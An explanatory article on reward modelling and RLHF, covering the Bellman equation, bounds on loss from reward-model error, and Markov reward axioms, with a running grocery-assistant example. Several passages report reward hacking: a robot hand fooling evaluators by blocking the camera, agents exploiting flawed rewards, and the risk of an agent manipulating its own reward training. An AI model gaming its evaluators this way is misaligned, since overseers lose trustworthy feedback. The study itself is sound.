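# Reward modelling: learning a principal's utility function and training AI systems on it

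## What reward modelling is and where it came from

Reward modelling trains an AI system when nobody can write down exactly what the system should do. People judge samples of the system's behaviour, a separate model learns to predict their judgements, and the system then learns by trial and error to get high scores from that model. Companies that build chatbots rely heavily on the method, but it is older than their chatbots. One early demonstration used it to train a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip.

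Most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one. Saying what makes it good, in terms of the quantities a physics simulator keeps track of, is much harder. Researchers at OpenAI spent two hours trying, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the code they ended up with. In words, it comes to this:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor effort + 0.05 × backward speed)

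The robot receives this number at every moment and trains to make the total large. Doubling the spin doubles the reward. Raising the body from a height of 1 to 2, with the last two terms at zero, only increases the bracket from 1.3 to 1.6, or about 23%. No term covers landing upright or looking like a backflip. A robot trained on the formula does flip, but much more clumsily than one trained on human judgements. To provide those judgements, an evaluator watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one about 900 times, which took less than an hour.

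Some tasks are harder to write a reward for than a backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A reward for either task has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. If the reward simply increases as the camera sees fewer objects on the table, a robot can earn the maximum reward by sweeping the plates onto the floor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects several similar failures that happened in practice, including agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

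### The basic terms

Suppose Ana hands her weekly grocery shopping to an AI assistant. Ana is the **principal**, the person or organization whose interests the system should serve. The assistant is the **agent**, the system that acts for her. Its **policy** is its rule for choosing actions based on the current state. For example, if the milk has run out and six guests are coming on Friday, the policy might be to order milk and a large chicken.

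A **reward function**, *r*, assigns a number to each step the agent takes. The **return** is the sum of these rewards over the whole course of action, discounted so that later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a **discount factor**, γ, between 0 and 1. If each weekly order is a step, three orders earn rewards of 4, 2 and 5, and γ is 0.9, the return is 4 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 5 = 9.85. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to achieve a high expected return. Such a policy may accept a poor order this week to get better ones later, a trade-off that the Bellman equation expresses exactly.

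Ana's **utility function** gives a number to a whole outcome, such as a year of eating, so that ranking gambles by their expected number matches how Ana ranks them. If a year of excellent food gets 100, a dull but reliable year 60, and a year with serious food poisoning 0, then a coin toss between the best and the worst has an expected utility of 50, and Ana takes the dull year. Weekly scores may not add up to her utility, because she might care about variety, for instance, which no single order has. The **true reward**, *r\**, is the reward that would express her utility exactly, if such a reward exists.

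Ana's **welfare** is how well things actually go for her. She may pick crisps every week, give top marks to every order that includes them, and be worse off for it. Her choices and approval are evidence about her welfare, often good evidence, but they are not the same thing.

The method works from Ana's evaluations. A **reward model** is a model trained to predict them, and its score is the **learned reward**, *r̂*. When an assistant scores very high on *r̂*, the reward model predicts that Ana would rate her groceries very highly, which is not the same as Ana being well fed.

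### Learning what to achieve, then how

The name and general scheme come from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), written by a group mostly at DeepMind. The goal was to build agents that behave as their user intends, and the scheme separates learning *what* to achieve from learning *how* to achieve it. The reward model learns what to achieve by fitting the user's feedback, which can take many forms, including comparisons, ratings and demonstrations. The agent learns how to achieve it through ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scores what the agent does and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores. Both run at the same time, so the user keeps seeing what the agent currently does and can correct the reward model when the agent stumbles on something that scores well and shouldn't.

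Leike and colleagues hoped that this would deal with a whole family of safety problems at once, and they give a short argument that it could. If the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as intended isn't empty, one can define a reward that the agent receives every few steps exactly when its history belongs to that set. Any policy that is optimal for this reward behaves as intended. The argument is valid but establishes little, because the reward function it describes already contains the whole answer. As the paper acknowledges, it doesn't show that a neural network could represent such a function or learn it from a practical number of human judgements. The case for reward modelling depends mainly on two assumptions.

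One assumption behind reward modelling is that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. The argument for it is that most people manage to work out what others want, and that machine learning has done well with other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog, once it had enough labelled examples. This is plausible, but how much accuracy is enough depends on how the model is used. A cat detector that is right 99% of the time is good, but a reward model with the same accuracy could be bad, because the training that follows searches for high scores and may well find them in the 1% of cases the model gets wrong. Leike and colleagues concede that a reward model which captures most of the objective can still lead the agent to degenerate solutions.

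The other assumption is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If this holds, a person can train an agent to do things she couldn't do herself, which gives the method most of its advantage over imitation. For example, she can see that a robot has fallen on its head without knowing how to drive its joints. Leike and colleagues draw an analogy with computer science, where finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They grant that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as giving it, but reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to judge than to produce.

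Judgements that are easier to make can still be wrong. In one of the 2017 experiments, OpenAI recounts, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the evaluators into thinking it was grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth visible, but this kind of fix depends on someone noticing the trick.

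Some outputs are too long or too technical for anyone to judge unaided. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel, where someone would have to read the whole book to give a single piece of feedback. They propose recursive reward modelling, which trains helper agents by the same method on smaller tasks, such as summarising the plot or checking the grammar. The user then judges the novel with the helpers' assistance. Agents trained this way can help evaluate more capable ones, and the process repeats. They leave open whether the helpers' mistakes shrink or accumulate as it does.

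### Why keep the reward separate

A developer could skip the reward model and train the policy directly from human feedback. The main argument against this is that it takes too much human time. The backflipping robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, which is too much for a person to judge in full. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, put the share of behaviour that a person has to review when a reward model is used at around 0.1%. The user also doesn't have to work out which of many earlier moves led to a win, a problem known as credit assignment. She judges results, and the learning algorithm traces them back to actions.

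The split also helps developers find faults. When the agent misbehaves, they can ask whether the reward model scored the behaviour wrongly or the policy failed to pursue a correct score. They can also test the reward model on its own, which Kaufmann and colleagues list as a practical benefit, and switch to a more capable agent without collecting all the feedback again.

Leike and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that someone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for. This seems too strong, partly because of what the same paper calls the "reward-result gap". An agent with a good reward function may explore too little, or its training may stall, and it then behaves as if it had a different reward function. A modern reward model is also itself a large neural network, no easier to interpret than the policy.

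### Whose preferences

The 2018 paper deliberately leaves out what it calls the "preference payload": whose preferences the agent should follow, how to weigh different users' preferences against each other, and when the agent should disobey. It considers only one agent and one user, and claims that the method is neutral on these questions as long as someone provides enough feedback.

This is right as a statement about the mathematics. In practice, though, somebody supplies the feedback, and who that is settles the question, whether or not anyone meant it to. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when a language model developer pools the labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors into one reward model, the resulting policy optimises an implicit rule for aggregating preferences, and there is no reason to think that rule is society's own.

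The choice of principal matters even when the principal is a single, clearly identified person. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, which counts everyone the system affects. They imagine a developer, Mark, who builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is polarising the country, and keeps running it. The system does what Mark wants, and a perfect model of his evaluations would make it do so more efficiently.

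### The economist's principal and agent

Economists used the terms "principal" and "agent" first, for a somewhat different problem. For example, a company hires a salesperson who has her own interests and knows things the company doesn't, such as how hard she worked. The company can't change what she wants, so it pays her a bonus for sales, which *Of Models and Tin Men* (2023) gives as an example of the standard remedy. Agency costs are what the company loses because her interests still differ from its own, plus what it spends on contracts and supervision.

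In this theory, the conflict of interest does little harm unless the agent has information the principal can't see. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) cites a result from the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort that if the agent has no private information, the principal can write a contract that controls her perfectly, even when their aims conflict.

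In reward modelling, the designer tries to write the agent's objective rather than bargain with interests the agent already has. The reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the policy, not a wage. Korinek and Balwit break the designer's task into steps that can each go wrong: the principal has to work out what her goals are, convey them to the agent, and have the agent turn them into the right actions. Hidden effort is no longer the main problem, because a principal who could watch everything the agent did would still be in difficulty if she had conveyed the wrong goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, treat this as the usual situation, since the objectives designers give to agents often cover only part of what the principal cares about. Hadfield-Menell argues elsewhere, in a passage that *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes, that the gap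 between the specified reward and the true objective creates the principal–agent problem in AI, so on this view the designer creates the conflict of interest by accident.

Korinek and Balwit think the difference between an employer and an AI designer is not very deep. They describe an employer as a designer who has very limited access to the agent's workings and uses incentives as a workaround, and they say that parents and military leaders do manage some reprogramming of human goals. This is partly right, but an employee given a foolish bonus scheme still understands what the company is for, and may quietly ignore the scheme's sillier implications. The law relies on that understanding when it places a fiduciary duty on doctors and trustees, which *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes as a duty of loyalty and care that extends beyond the terms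 of any contract. A policy trained on a foolish reward lacks this safeguard unless someone has managed to train it in.

### A short history

Researchers tried to infer rewards from people's behaviour before they tried asking for people's opinions. In inverse reinforcement learning, for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000, a program watches a person perform a task and infers the reward function that would make the person's behaviour sensible. This method needs someone who can perform the task well, and it has trouble distinguishing between the many reward functions that fit the same behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues also note that people often don't demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. Other researchers had people rate an agent's actions directly, and the best-known system of this kind is TAMER, from 2009. In 2011 two groups independently introduced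 preference-based reinforcement learning, which infers the objective from qualitative judgements such as "this attempt was better than that one". The early systems were small, with only a few moving parts and hand-picked features. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up by using deep neural networks for both the reward model and the policy, and tested it on Atari games and simulated robots.

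Language models came next. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on human preferences in 2019 and then moved on to summaries. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, researchers train a model to write summaries, have people compare them, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and use reinforcement learning to fine-tune the summary model to score well on the reward model. InstructGPT and ChatGPT applied the same method to general instructions and conversation in 2022. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF, only caught on around then; Christiano and colleagues had called their work preference-based reinforcement learning.

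In 2026 reward models are still used mainly to tune language models. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes RLHF as the process that makes these models' outputs honest, helpful and harmless. That overstates what RLHF achieves, but it is a fair description of what developers are aiming for. Developers also use reward models after training, to score several candidate answers and keep the best. Outside chatbots, researchers have applied reward models to image generation and robotics. The judgements used to train reward models no longer have to come from people. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing body of work in which one AI model supplies the feedback that trains the reward for another.

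## How the Bellman equation turns a reward into behaviour

A reward function scores one step at a time, but each step also affects which steps the agent can take later, so a good action may earn little at first. The Bellman equation, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, accounts for this by defining the value of each situation in terms of the values of the situations that can follow it. Once an agent has those values, it can choose well by comparing a few numbers.

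### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a **Markov decision process**, which has five parts:

- the states the agent can be in
- the actions it can take in each state
- the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for a given state and action
- the reward function, *r*(*s*, *a*), for taking action *a* in state *s*
- the discount factor, γ

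Suppose Ana has asked her assistant for a report on her household spending, and it has finished a draft. It can hand in the draft unchecked, which has a true reward of 5 and ends the task. Or it can check the draft first, which has a reward of −1 because it takes time, and then hand in the checked version for a reward of 10. The discount factor is 0.9.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. This is why the unchecked draft and the checked draft have to be separate states. If they were combined into a single "draft" state, the same action would earn 5 on some occasions and 10 on others, and the assistant couldn't predict which. A designer can usually fix this by including more of the history in the state, but the number of states then grows quickly.

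Yu and colleagues point out in their survey that the environment determines the states, actions and transitions, but somebody has to design the reward. Whether the draft has been checked is a fact about the draft, but the reward of 10 for handing it in has to come from Ana or from somebody's guess about what she wants.

### The equation

The value function, *V*(*s*), is the expected return from state *s* if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

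*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E *V*(*s′*) ]

*s′* is the next state. The first term in the bracket is the immediate reward, and the second covers the rewards after it. In the second term, *V*(*s′*) is the value of the next state, E averages that value over the possible next states according to their probabilities, and γ reduces the average because those rewards start one step later. "Max" selects the action that makes the total largest.

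The quantity in the bracket has its own name, *Q*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E *V*(*s′*)

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. The best policy picks the action with the highest *Q* in every state.

In Ana's case, the checked draft has a value of 10. Handing in the unchecked draft has a *Q* of 5, and checking it has a *Q* of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The best policy is to check, even though checking has the lowest immediate reward of all the steps.

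The averaging matters when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose one check in five turns up a problem the assistant can't fix, which leaves a report worth only 2. The expected value after checking is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, and the *Q* of checking falls to −1 + 0.9 × 8.4 = 6.56, which is still better than 5.

The best policy also depends on what happens after the report. Suppose checks always work, but a new draft arrives as soon as the assistant hands one in, without end. Handing in every draft unchecked now earns 5 at every step, for a total of 50. Checking every draft takes two steps per report and earns a total of about 42. The best policy is now not to check, even though Ana's rewards for each step haven't changed.

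### What the discount factor does

Without discounting, the rewards in an endless task could add up to infinity. Two policies could then both have an infinite return, even if one of them earned twice as much at every step, and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them. A γ below 1 prevents this as long as no single reward is larger than some number *R*. The return is then at most

*R* + γ*R* + γ²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − γ)

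To see why, call the sum *S*. Multiplying it by γ gives the same series without its first term, so *S* − γ*S* = *R*. With *R* = 10 and γ = 0.9, no return can exceed 100.

The discount factor also affects what the agent does. Checking the report is better only if −1 + 10γ is more than 5, so γ must be above 0.6. At 0.5, the assistant hands in the draft unchecked. Choosing γ is therefore partly a decision about what the principal wants, and Benthall and Shekman list it among the things a designer must settle when assessing a principal's interests.

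People's own attitudes to delay make this difficult. Someone may prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but prefer £110 in a year and a day to £100 in a year. No constant γ can produce both choices, because both depend on whether 100 is greater than 110γ. Benthall and Shekman note that people tend to discount in this inconsistent way, which economists call hyperbolic discounting. They suggest that a system could assume one level of patience when learning someone's rewards and a higher one when giving advice, which is similar to what a good financial adviser does. But such a system is no longer just following Ana's preferences, and somebody has to decide how patient she ought to be.

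### Solving the equation exactly

*V* appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, so it isn't obvious where to start. When the transitions and rewards are known, value iteration solves it by starting with a guess and improving it:

1. Give every state a provisional value, such as 0.
2. For every action in every state, add its reward to γ times the expected provisional value of the next state.
3. Make the largest of these totals the state's new provisional value.
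4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values barely change, then choose the action with the highest *Q* in each state.

In the original example, where the task ends with one report, the first round gives the checked draft a value of 10. The unchecked draft gets 5, because the calculation still uses the checked draft's starting value of 0. The second round uses the new value of 10, which raises the unchecked draft's value to 8. A third round changes nothing, so the procedure is finished.

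Repeated Bellman updates always converge when γ is below 1. The rewards are known exactly, so any error in a new value has to come from the old values of the next states, and γ shrinks those errors. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, for *Q*, the largest error after *k* rounds is at most γ to the power *k* times its starting value. Reducing the error to a tenth takes at most 22 rounds at γ = 0.9, but can take 230 at γ = 0.99.

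The calculation can usually stop before the values settle completely. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) gives a stopping rule: if the last round changed no value by more than *d*, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most 2*d*γ / (1 − γ). It adds that the policy is often the best one long before the values settle. In the example of Ana's report, the values after the first round already show that checking is better.

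### Estimating it from experience

Value iteration needs a complete list of states and the probability of every transition. This is feasible for two drafts of a report, but a situation described by 50 yes-or-no facts has more than a quadrillion possible states. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) calls exact solutions intractable except for low-dimensional problems. Practical methods instead use the agent's experience to estimate what value iteration would compute.

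Q-learning keeps an estimate of *Q* for each action in each state. Every time the agent takes a step, the algorithm moves the relevant estimate towards what the step has just revealed:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − old *Q*(*s*, *a*) ]

The learning rate, α, controls how far the estimate moves. The main difference from value iteration is that the update uses the one next state that occurred, rather than an average over all possible next states. Over many steps, the estimate comes to reflect that average because likely states occur more often.

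Suppose all the estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, and the assistant checks its draft and hands it in several times. After the first attempt, its estimate for checking is −0.5, because the update includes the penalty for checking but not yet the later reward. Its estimate for handing in a checked draft has risen to 5. On the second attempt, this 5 enters the update for checking, and the estimate for checking rises to 1.5. It rises to 3.625 and then 5.25 on the next two attempts, and approaches the true value of 8 with further repetition.

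An assistant that always took the action with the highest current estimate would never get that far. After trying each option once, it would estimate 2.5 for handing in the unchecked draft and −0.5 for checking, so it would never check again. Learning agents therefore have to sometimes take actions that look worse.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent performs the task many times, and the algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to better returns than average. The assistant gets a return of 8 when it checks a draft and 5 when it doesn't. If it currently checks half its drafts, its average return is 6.5, so the algorithm makes checking more likely. The algorithm doesn't need the transition probabilities, but the agent has to wait until enough of the later rewards have come in, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes about methods that learn from complete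 returns. Many systems reduce the wait by also learning a value function, which predicts the rest of the return. Developers train language models with methods from this family, adapted in ways that a later section describes.

All of these methods can fail from too little exploration or data. When they work, they approach the policy the exact equation would give, so the exact equation is useful for studying the effects of a wrong reward.

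### Putting the learned reward in

The Bellman equation works the same way wherever the rewards come from. Benthall and Shekman write it out for the principal of a fiduciary AI system and then propose using a learned stand-in as the reward. In the notation used here, this gives:

*V̂*(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *r̂*(*s*, *a*) + γ E *V̂*(*s′*) ]

The recursion hasn't changed, but *V̂* is now the best return the agent can get according to the reward model, and nothing in the equation compares it with Ana's real preferences. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) includes a diagram in which the person's preferences affect the agent's reward only through the feedback. If the feedback leaves something out, the agent can't recover it by planning better.

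For any given policy, the error in its return is the expected discounted sum of the errors in *r̂* at each step. These errors do harm when they favour one course of action over another. If a reward model instead scores every step of an endless task 0.5 too high, then at γ = 0.9 every return is 5 too high, and the error does no harm because the ranking of policies stays the same.

Suppose the reward model for Ana's reports is a little too generous to unchecked reports and a little too harsh on checked ones:

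| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Handing in the unchecked report | 5 | 7 |
| Checking the report | −1 | −1 |
| Handing in the checked report | 10 | 8.5 |
| *Q* of handing it in unchecked | 5 | 7 |
| *Q* of checking first | 8 | 6.65 |

(The −1 here is a score for the checking itself. Whether people really judge a step that way, or by where it leads, is a question for a later section.)

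The *Q* of checking is now −1 + 0.9 × 8.5 = 6.65, which is less than 7, so the assistant hands in the report unchecked and gets a true return of 5 instead of 8. Ana loses 3, even though no single score is off by more than 2, because two of the errors favour handing in the report unchecked. The reward model overrates that option by 2 and underrates checking by 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. Together that is 3.35, slightly more than checking's true advantage of 3.

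This reward model also ranks all three steps correctly, so it would always give the right answer if Ana asked which of two reports she would prefer. But to produce the right behaviour, its scores must also reflect roughly *how much* better a checked report is. If the other two scores stayed the same, the assistant would go back to checking only if the checked report scored more than about 8.9.

### A limit on the loss

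How bad can the result be if the errors in the learned reward *r̂* are small? Suppose that *r̂* is within ε of the true reward for every action in every state. Let π\* be the best policy for the true reward and π̂ the best policy for *r̂*. For any policy, let *G* be its true expected return and *Ĝ* its expected return under *r̂*.

Consider a single policy first. At each step the two rewards differ by at most ε, so its two returns differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε / (1 − γ). This gives the first and third of the following lines:

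*G*(π\*) ≤ *Ĝ*(π\*) + ε / (1 − γ)

*Ĝ*(π\*) ≤ *Ĝ*(π̂)

*Ĝ*(π̂) ≤ *G*(π̂) + ε / (1 − γ)

The second line holds because π̂ is the best policy for *r̂*. Putting the three together gives

*G*(π\*) − *G*(π̂) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)

The left-hand side is the loss in true value. If the trained policy falls short of the best policy for *r̂* by some amount, that amount is added to the bound. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses much the same argument to prove a result about average error, which comes up again later.

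For Ana's report, ε is 2 and the bound is 2 × 2 / 0.1 = 40, while the actual loss was 3. The bound is loose here because the task ends after one or two steps, before the errors can accumulate.

In a long task the loss can reach the bound. Suppose that at every step, forever, the assistant chooses between two kinds of report with true rewards of 6 and 10, and the reward model scores both 8, so each score is off by 2. Because the scores are equal, a policy that always picks the worse kind is optimal for *r̂*. It loses 4 at every step, for a discounted total of 4 / 0.1 = 40. If γ were 0.99, the total would be 400.

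Whether a loss of 40 is serious depends on how much there was to gain. *STARC* (2023) criticises a related bound in Gleave and colleagues' paper for this reason, and argues that the loss should be compared with the total reward available. In the endless task, the best policy has a return of 100 and the worst has a return of 60, so a loss of 40 is the whole difference between them. A reward model that is never wrong by more than 2 can therefore leave Ana with the worst policy.

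### The trouble with "everywhere"

The bound holds only if ε covers the reward model's error on every action in every state, including states that never appeared in the training data. A developer can measure the error only on behaviour that someone has judged. Collecting feedback until that error is low gives good evidence about similar situations, but it isn't enough to make reward modelling safe, because it doesn't limit the error in unfamiliar ones.

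An agent that maximises *r̂* may well end up in those unfamiliar situations. Suppose the reward model is exactly right everywhere except in one state ten steps away, where it gives 100 for something worthless. Even if the steps on the way earn nothing, that state is worth 0.9¹⁰ × 100, or about 35, to the assistant now, while the checked report is worth 8. The best policy for *r̂* is therefore to abandon the report and head for that state. The bound still holds, but ε is now 100, so it guarantees only that Ana won't lose more than 2,000.

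Gleave and colleagues built a reward function with this kind of flaw and called it Mirage. The agent in their experiment was a point that had to get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage was identical to the true reward except near one distant spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. An agent moving at random rarely reached that spot, so Mirage looked very accurate on the random agent's movements. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.036 for an ordinary reward model trained on examples of the true reward.

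Training gave the opposite result. Agents trained on the ordinary reward model had an average true return of −5.5, almost as good as the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on Mirage got −30.4.

The researchers could detect the flaw by testing on a mixture of expert and random movements. The expert movements got the agent around the wall, and the random ones then took it away from the goal and towards the flawed spot. On this mixture, Mirage's distance from the true reward rose to 0.397. This is a sensible way to test a reward model, but covering most of a small maze is much easier than covering most of what an assistant might do for Ana.

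Good behaviour during training isn't strong evidence either. In the same experiments, Gleave and colleagues tested a method that learns a reward from demonstrations while training a policy. That policy did well, with a return of −5.4, but when they trained a new policy from scratch on the finished reward model, its return was −27.3. They suggest that the learned reward was reasonable for the moves the original policy made, but not for the different moves a new policy tried.

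Leike and colleagues proposed the obvious remedy, which is to keep collecting feedback while the agent trains. This helps a lot, but people can correct a mistake like the one ten steps away only after the agent has found it. Benthall and Shekman advise against updating the reward model this way for fiduciary systems, because an agent whose behaviour supplies the training data for its own reward could learn to manipulate the process. Freezing the reward model removes that opportunity but leaves any mistakes in unfamiliar states for the agent to find.

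## Whether a principal's utility can be written as a reward function

The bound on Ana's losses relies on comparing the learned reward with a true reward, *r\**, which may not exist. Ana's utility depends on a whole history, everything that happens from beginning to end, and some preferences between histories can't be represented by adding up scores for separate steps.

Suppose the assistant orders dinner on two evenings, choosing fish or pasta each time. Ana likes variety, so she prefers fish then pasta to fish twice, and pasta then fish to pasta twice. Fish then pasta differs from fish twice only on the second evening, so a reward function that scores each dinner on its own has to score pasta higher than fish. By the same reasoning, her preference for pasta then fish over pasta twice requires it to score fish higher than pasta. No such reward function can do both, whatever the discount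 factor.

The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that anything we mean by a goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out what must be true of someone's preferences for the hypothesis to hold, but neither confirms nor refutes it. The paper starts from the conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave for a utility function to exist.

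### When a utility function exists

The conditions, or axioms, apply to preferences between gambles, which assign probabilities to histories. A guaranteed history counts as a gamble that assigns it a probability of 1.

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, Ana prefers one or is indifferent. Given any two menus, she can pick one or say that she'd be equally happy with either.
- **Transitivity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. If she likes fish more than pasta and pasta more than soup, she likes fish more than soup.
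- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change her preference between them. If she prefers fish to pasta, she prefers a coin toss between fish and soup to a coin toss between pasta and soup.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. At some odds, a gamble between a year of excellent food and a year with food poisoning is as good to her as a dull year.

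Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value ranks gambles as that person does. The numbers come from the continuity axiom, which guarantees that for any outcome between the best and the worst, there is a gamble between those two that the person likes equally. If Ana's best year has a utility of 100 and her worst has 0, a utility of 60 for a dull year means she is indifferent between that year and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best year and a 40% chance of the worst. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

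### From utility to reward

The four axioms already give a kind of reward. Bowling and colleagues point out that one can define a step's reward as the change in utility when that step is added to the history so far. These changes add up to the utility of the whole history. Suppose Ana's utility is 0 before any dinners, 6 after one fish dinner, 7 after two fish dinners, and 12 after fish then pasta. The first fish dinner earns 6, a second earns 1, and pasta after fish earns 6.

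These rewards are correct, but the reward for fish depends on what Ana has already eaten, and in general a reward could depend on everything that has happened so far. With ten dishes, there are 10³⁰ possible histories after 30 dinners, and no agent can store a separate score for each. The Bellman equation also applies only when the reward depends on just the current state and action.

A reward that depends only on the latest step is called a **Markov reward**. To guarantee that one exists, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, **temporal γ-indifference**. Take any two histories, A and B, and put the same step *t* in front of both. The difference in utility between them must then be multiplied by a factor γ(*t*), between 0 and 1, which can depend on *t* but not on A or B:

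*u*(*t*·A) − *u*(*t*·B) = γ(*t*) [ *u*(A) − *u*(B) ]

*t*·A means *t* followed by A. The axiom expresses the same condition as indifference between two gambles, so it doesn't mention utilities. When γ(*t*) is 1, both gambles are coin tosses. One gives *t*·A or B, and the other gives A or *t*·B. Ana has to be indifferent between them, so she can't mind whether *t* delays history A or history B, even if she likes one much more.

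Rearranging the equation shows that *u*(*t*·A) − γ(*t*) *u*(A) is the same number for every history A. Calling this number *r*(*t*) gives the equation in the **Markov Reward Theorem**:

*u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) *u*(*h*)

The empty history has a utility of 0. By the theorem, someone's preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a utility function of this form represents them. The equation is the Bellman recursion without the choice of action. The preferences also determine the discounting. Rewards simply add up if γ(*t*) is always 1, later rewards count for less if it is below 1, and nothing after *t* counts if it is 0.

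Ana's taste for variety violates the fifth axiom. Suppose she likes a single dinner of fish as much as one of pasta. The difference in utility is 0, and multiplying it by γ(*t*) leaves it at 0. She would therefore have to be indifferent between fish and pasta even if she had fish yesterday. Bowling and colleagues prove that, apart from the upper limit on γ, the axiom is equivalent to a simpler condition from earlier work by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh. Under that condition, putting the same step in front of two histories never changes which one a person prefers.

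### When the principal sees more than the agent

So far, a history has consisted of what the agent observes. Ana also sees things the assistant doesn't, such as whether her guests finish their food. Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by defining histories in terms of the designer's observations. If the designer's preferences over those histories satisfy the five axioms, there is a reward that depends only on her latest observation and expresses her goals. She discounts each reward before passing it to the agent, which then only has to maximise the sum. If γ is 0.9 and the third dinner is worth 5 to her, the agent receives 0.9² × 5 = 4.05.

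This version is closest to reward modelling, but it assumes Ana supplies the reward at every step. A reward model has to predict that reward from the information it gets. If that information doesn't include the guests' reactions, the true reward still exists, but the model can at best predict its average over the reactions that might have occurred.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) starts from behaviour instead of preferences between histories. A designer picks a set of acceptable policies and looks for a reward that makes all of them optimal and every other policy worse. Such a reward does not always exist. One counterexample has two states and two actions, and three of the four possible policies are acceptable.

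A weekend of dinners has the same structure. The states are Friday and Saturday, and the actions are cooking and ordering a takeaway. Ana doesn't mind one takeaway, but she doesn't want two. For the three acceptable policies to be optimal, their returns must be equal:

- Cooking on both days and ordering only on Saturday differ only on Saturday, so Saturday's two rewards must be equal.
- Cooking on both days and ordering only on Friday differ only on Friday, so Friday's two rewards must be equal.

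Ordering on both days then has the same return as the others, so it is optimal too. The argument works in Abel and colleagues' example because the three acceptable policies together make both actions optimal in both states, and the fourth policy only combines those actions differently.

Ana could instead require only that every acceptable policy scores higher than two takeaways. If cooking earns 5, a takeaway earns 4 and γ is 0.9, the returns are 9.5 for cooking twice, 8.6 for a takeaway on Saturday only, 8.5 for one on Friday only, and 7.6 for two. The unacceptable policy now comes last, but cooking twice comes first, so a well-trained assistant never orders a takeaway. Ana may not mind, although she didn't ask for that. With fish and pasta, no reward function can meet even this weaker requirement.

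To see how common such cases are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each of many settings, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. At almost every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. The problem therefore extends beyond a few contrived cases, but random sets of policies aren't much like the tasks people care about, so we can infer little from this result about how often a real principal would run into the problem.

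### The case against a fixed discount factor

Most reinforcement learning uses the same γ at every step, while the Markov Reward Theorem lets it vary. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example where this matters. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down to the next path but can't climb back up. A designer gives a utility to each route, and we can then try to find rewards that match them with γ fixed at 0.9:

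| Route | Designer's utility | Return with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| Start on the middle path, jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start on the middle path, jump down after one step | 70 | 70 |
| Start on the high path, jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Start on the high path, jump down twice after one step | 60 | 60 |
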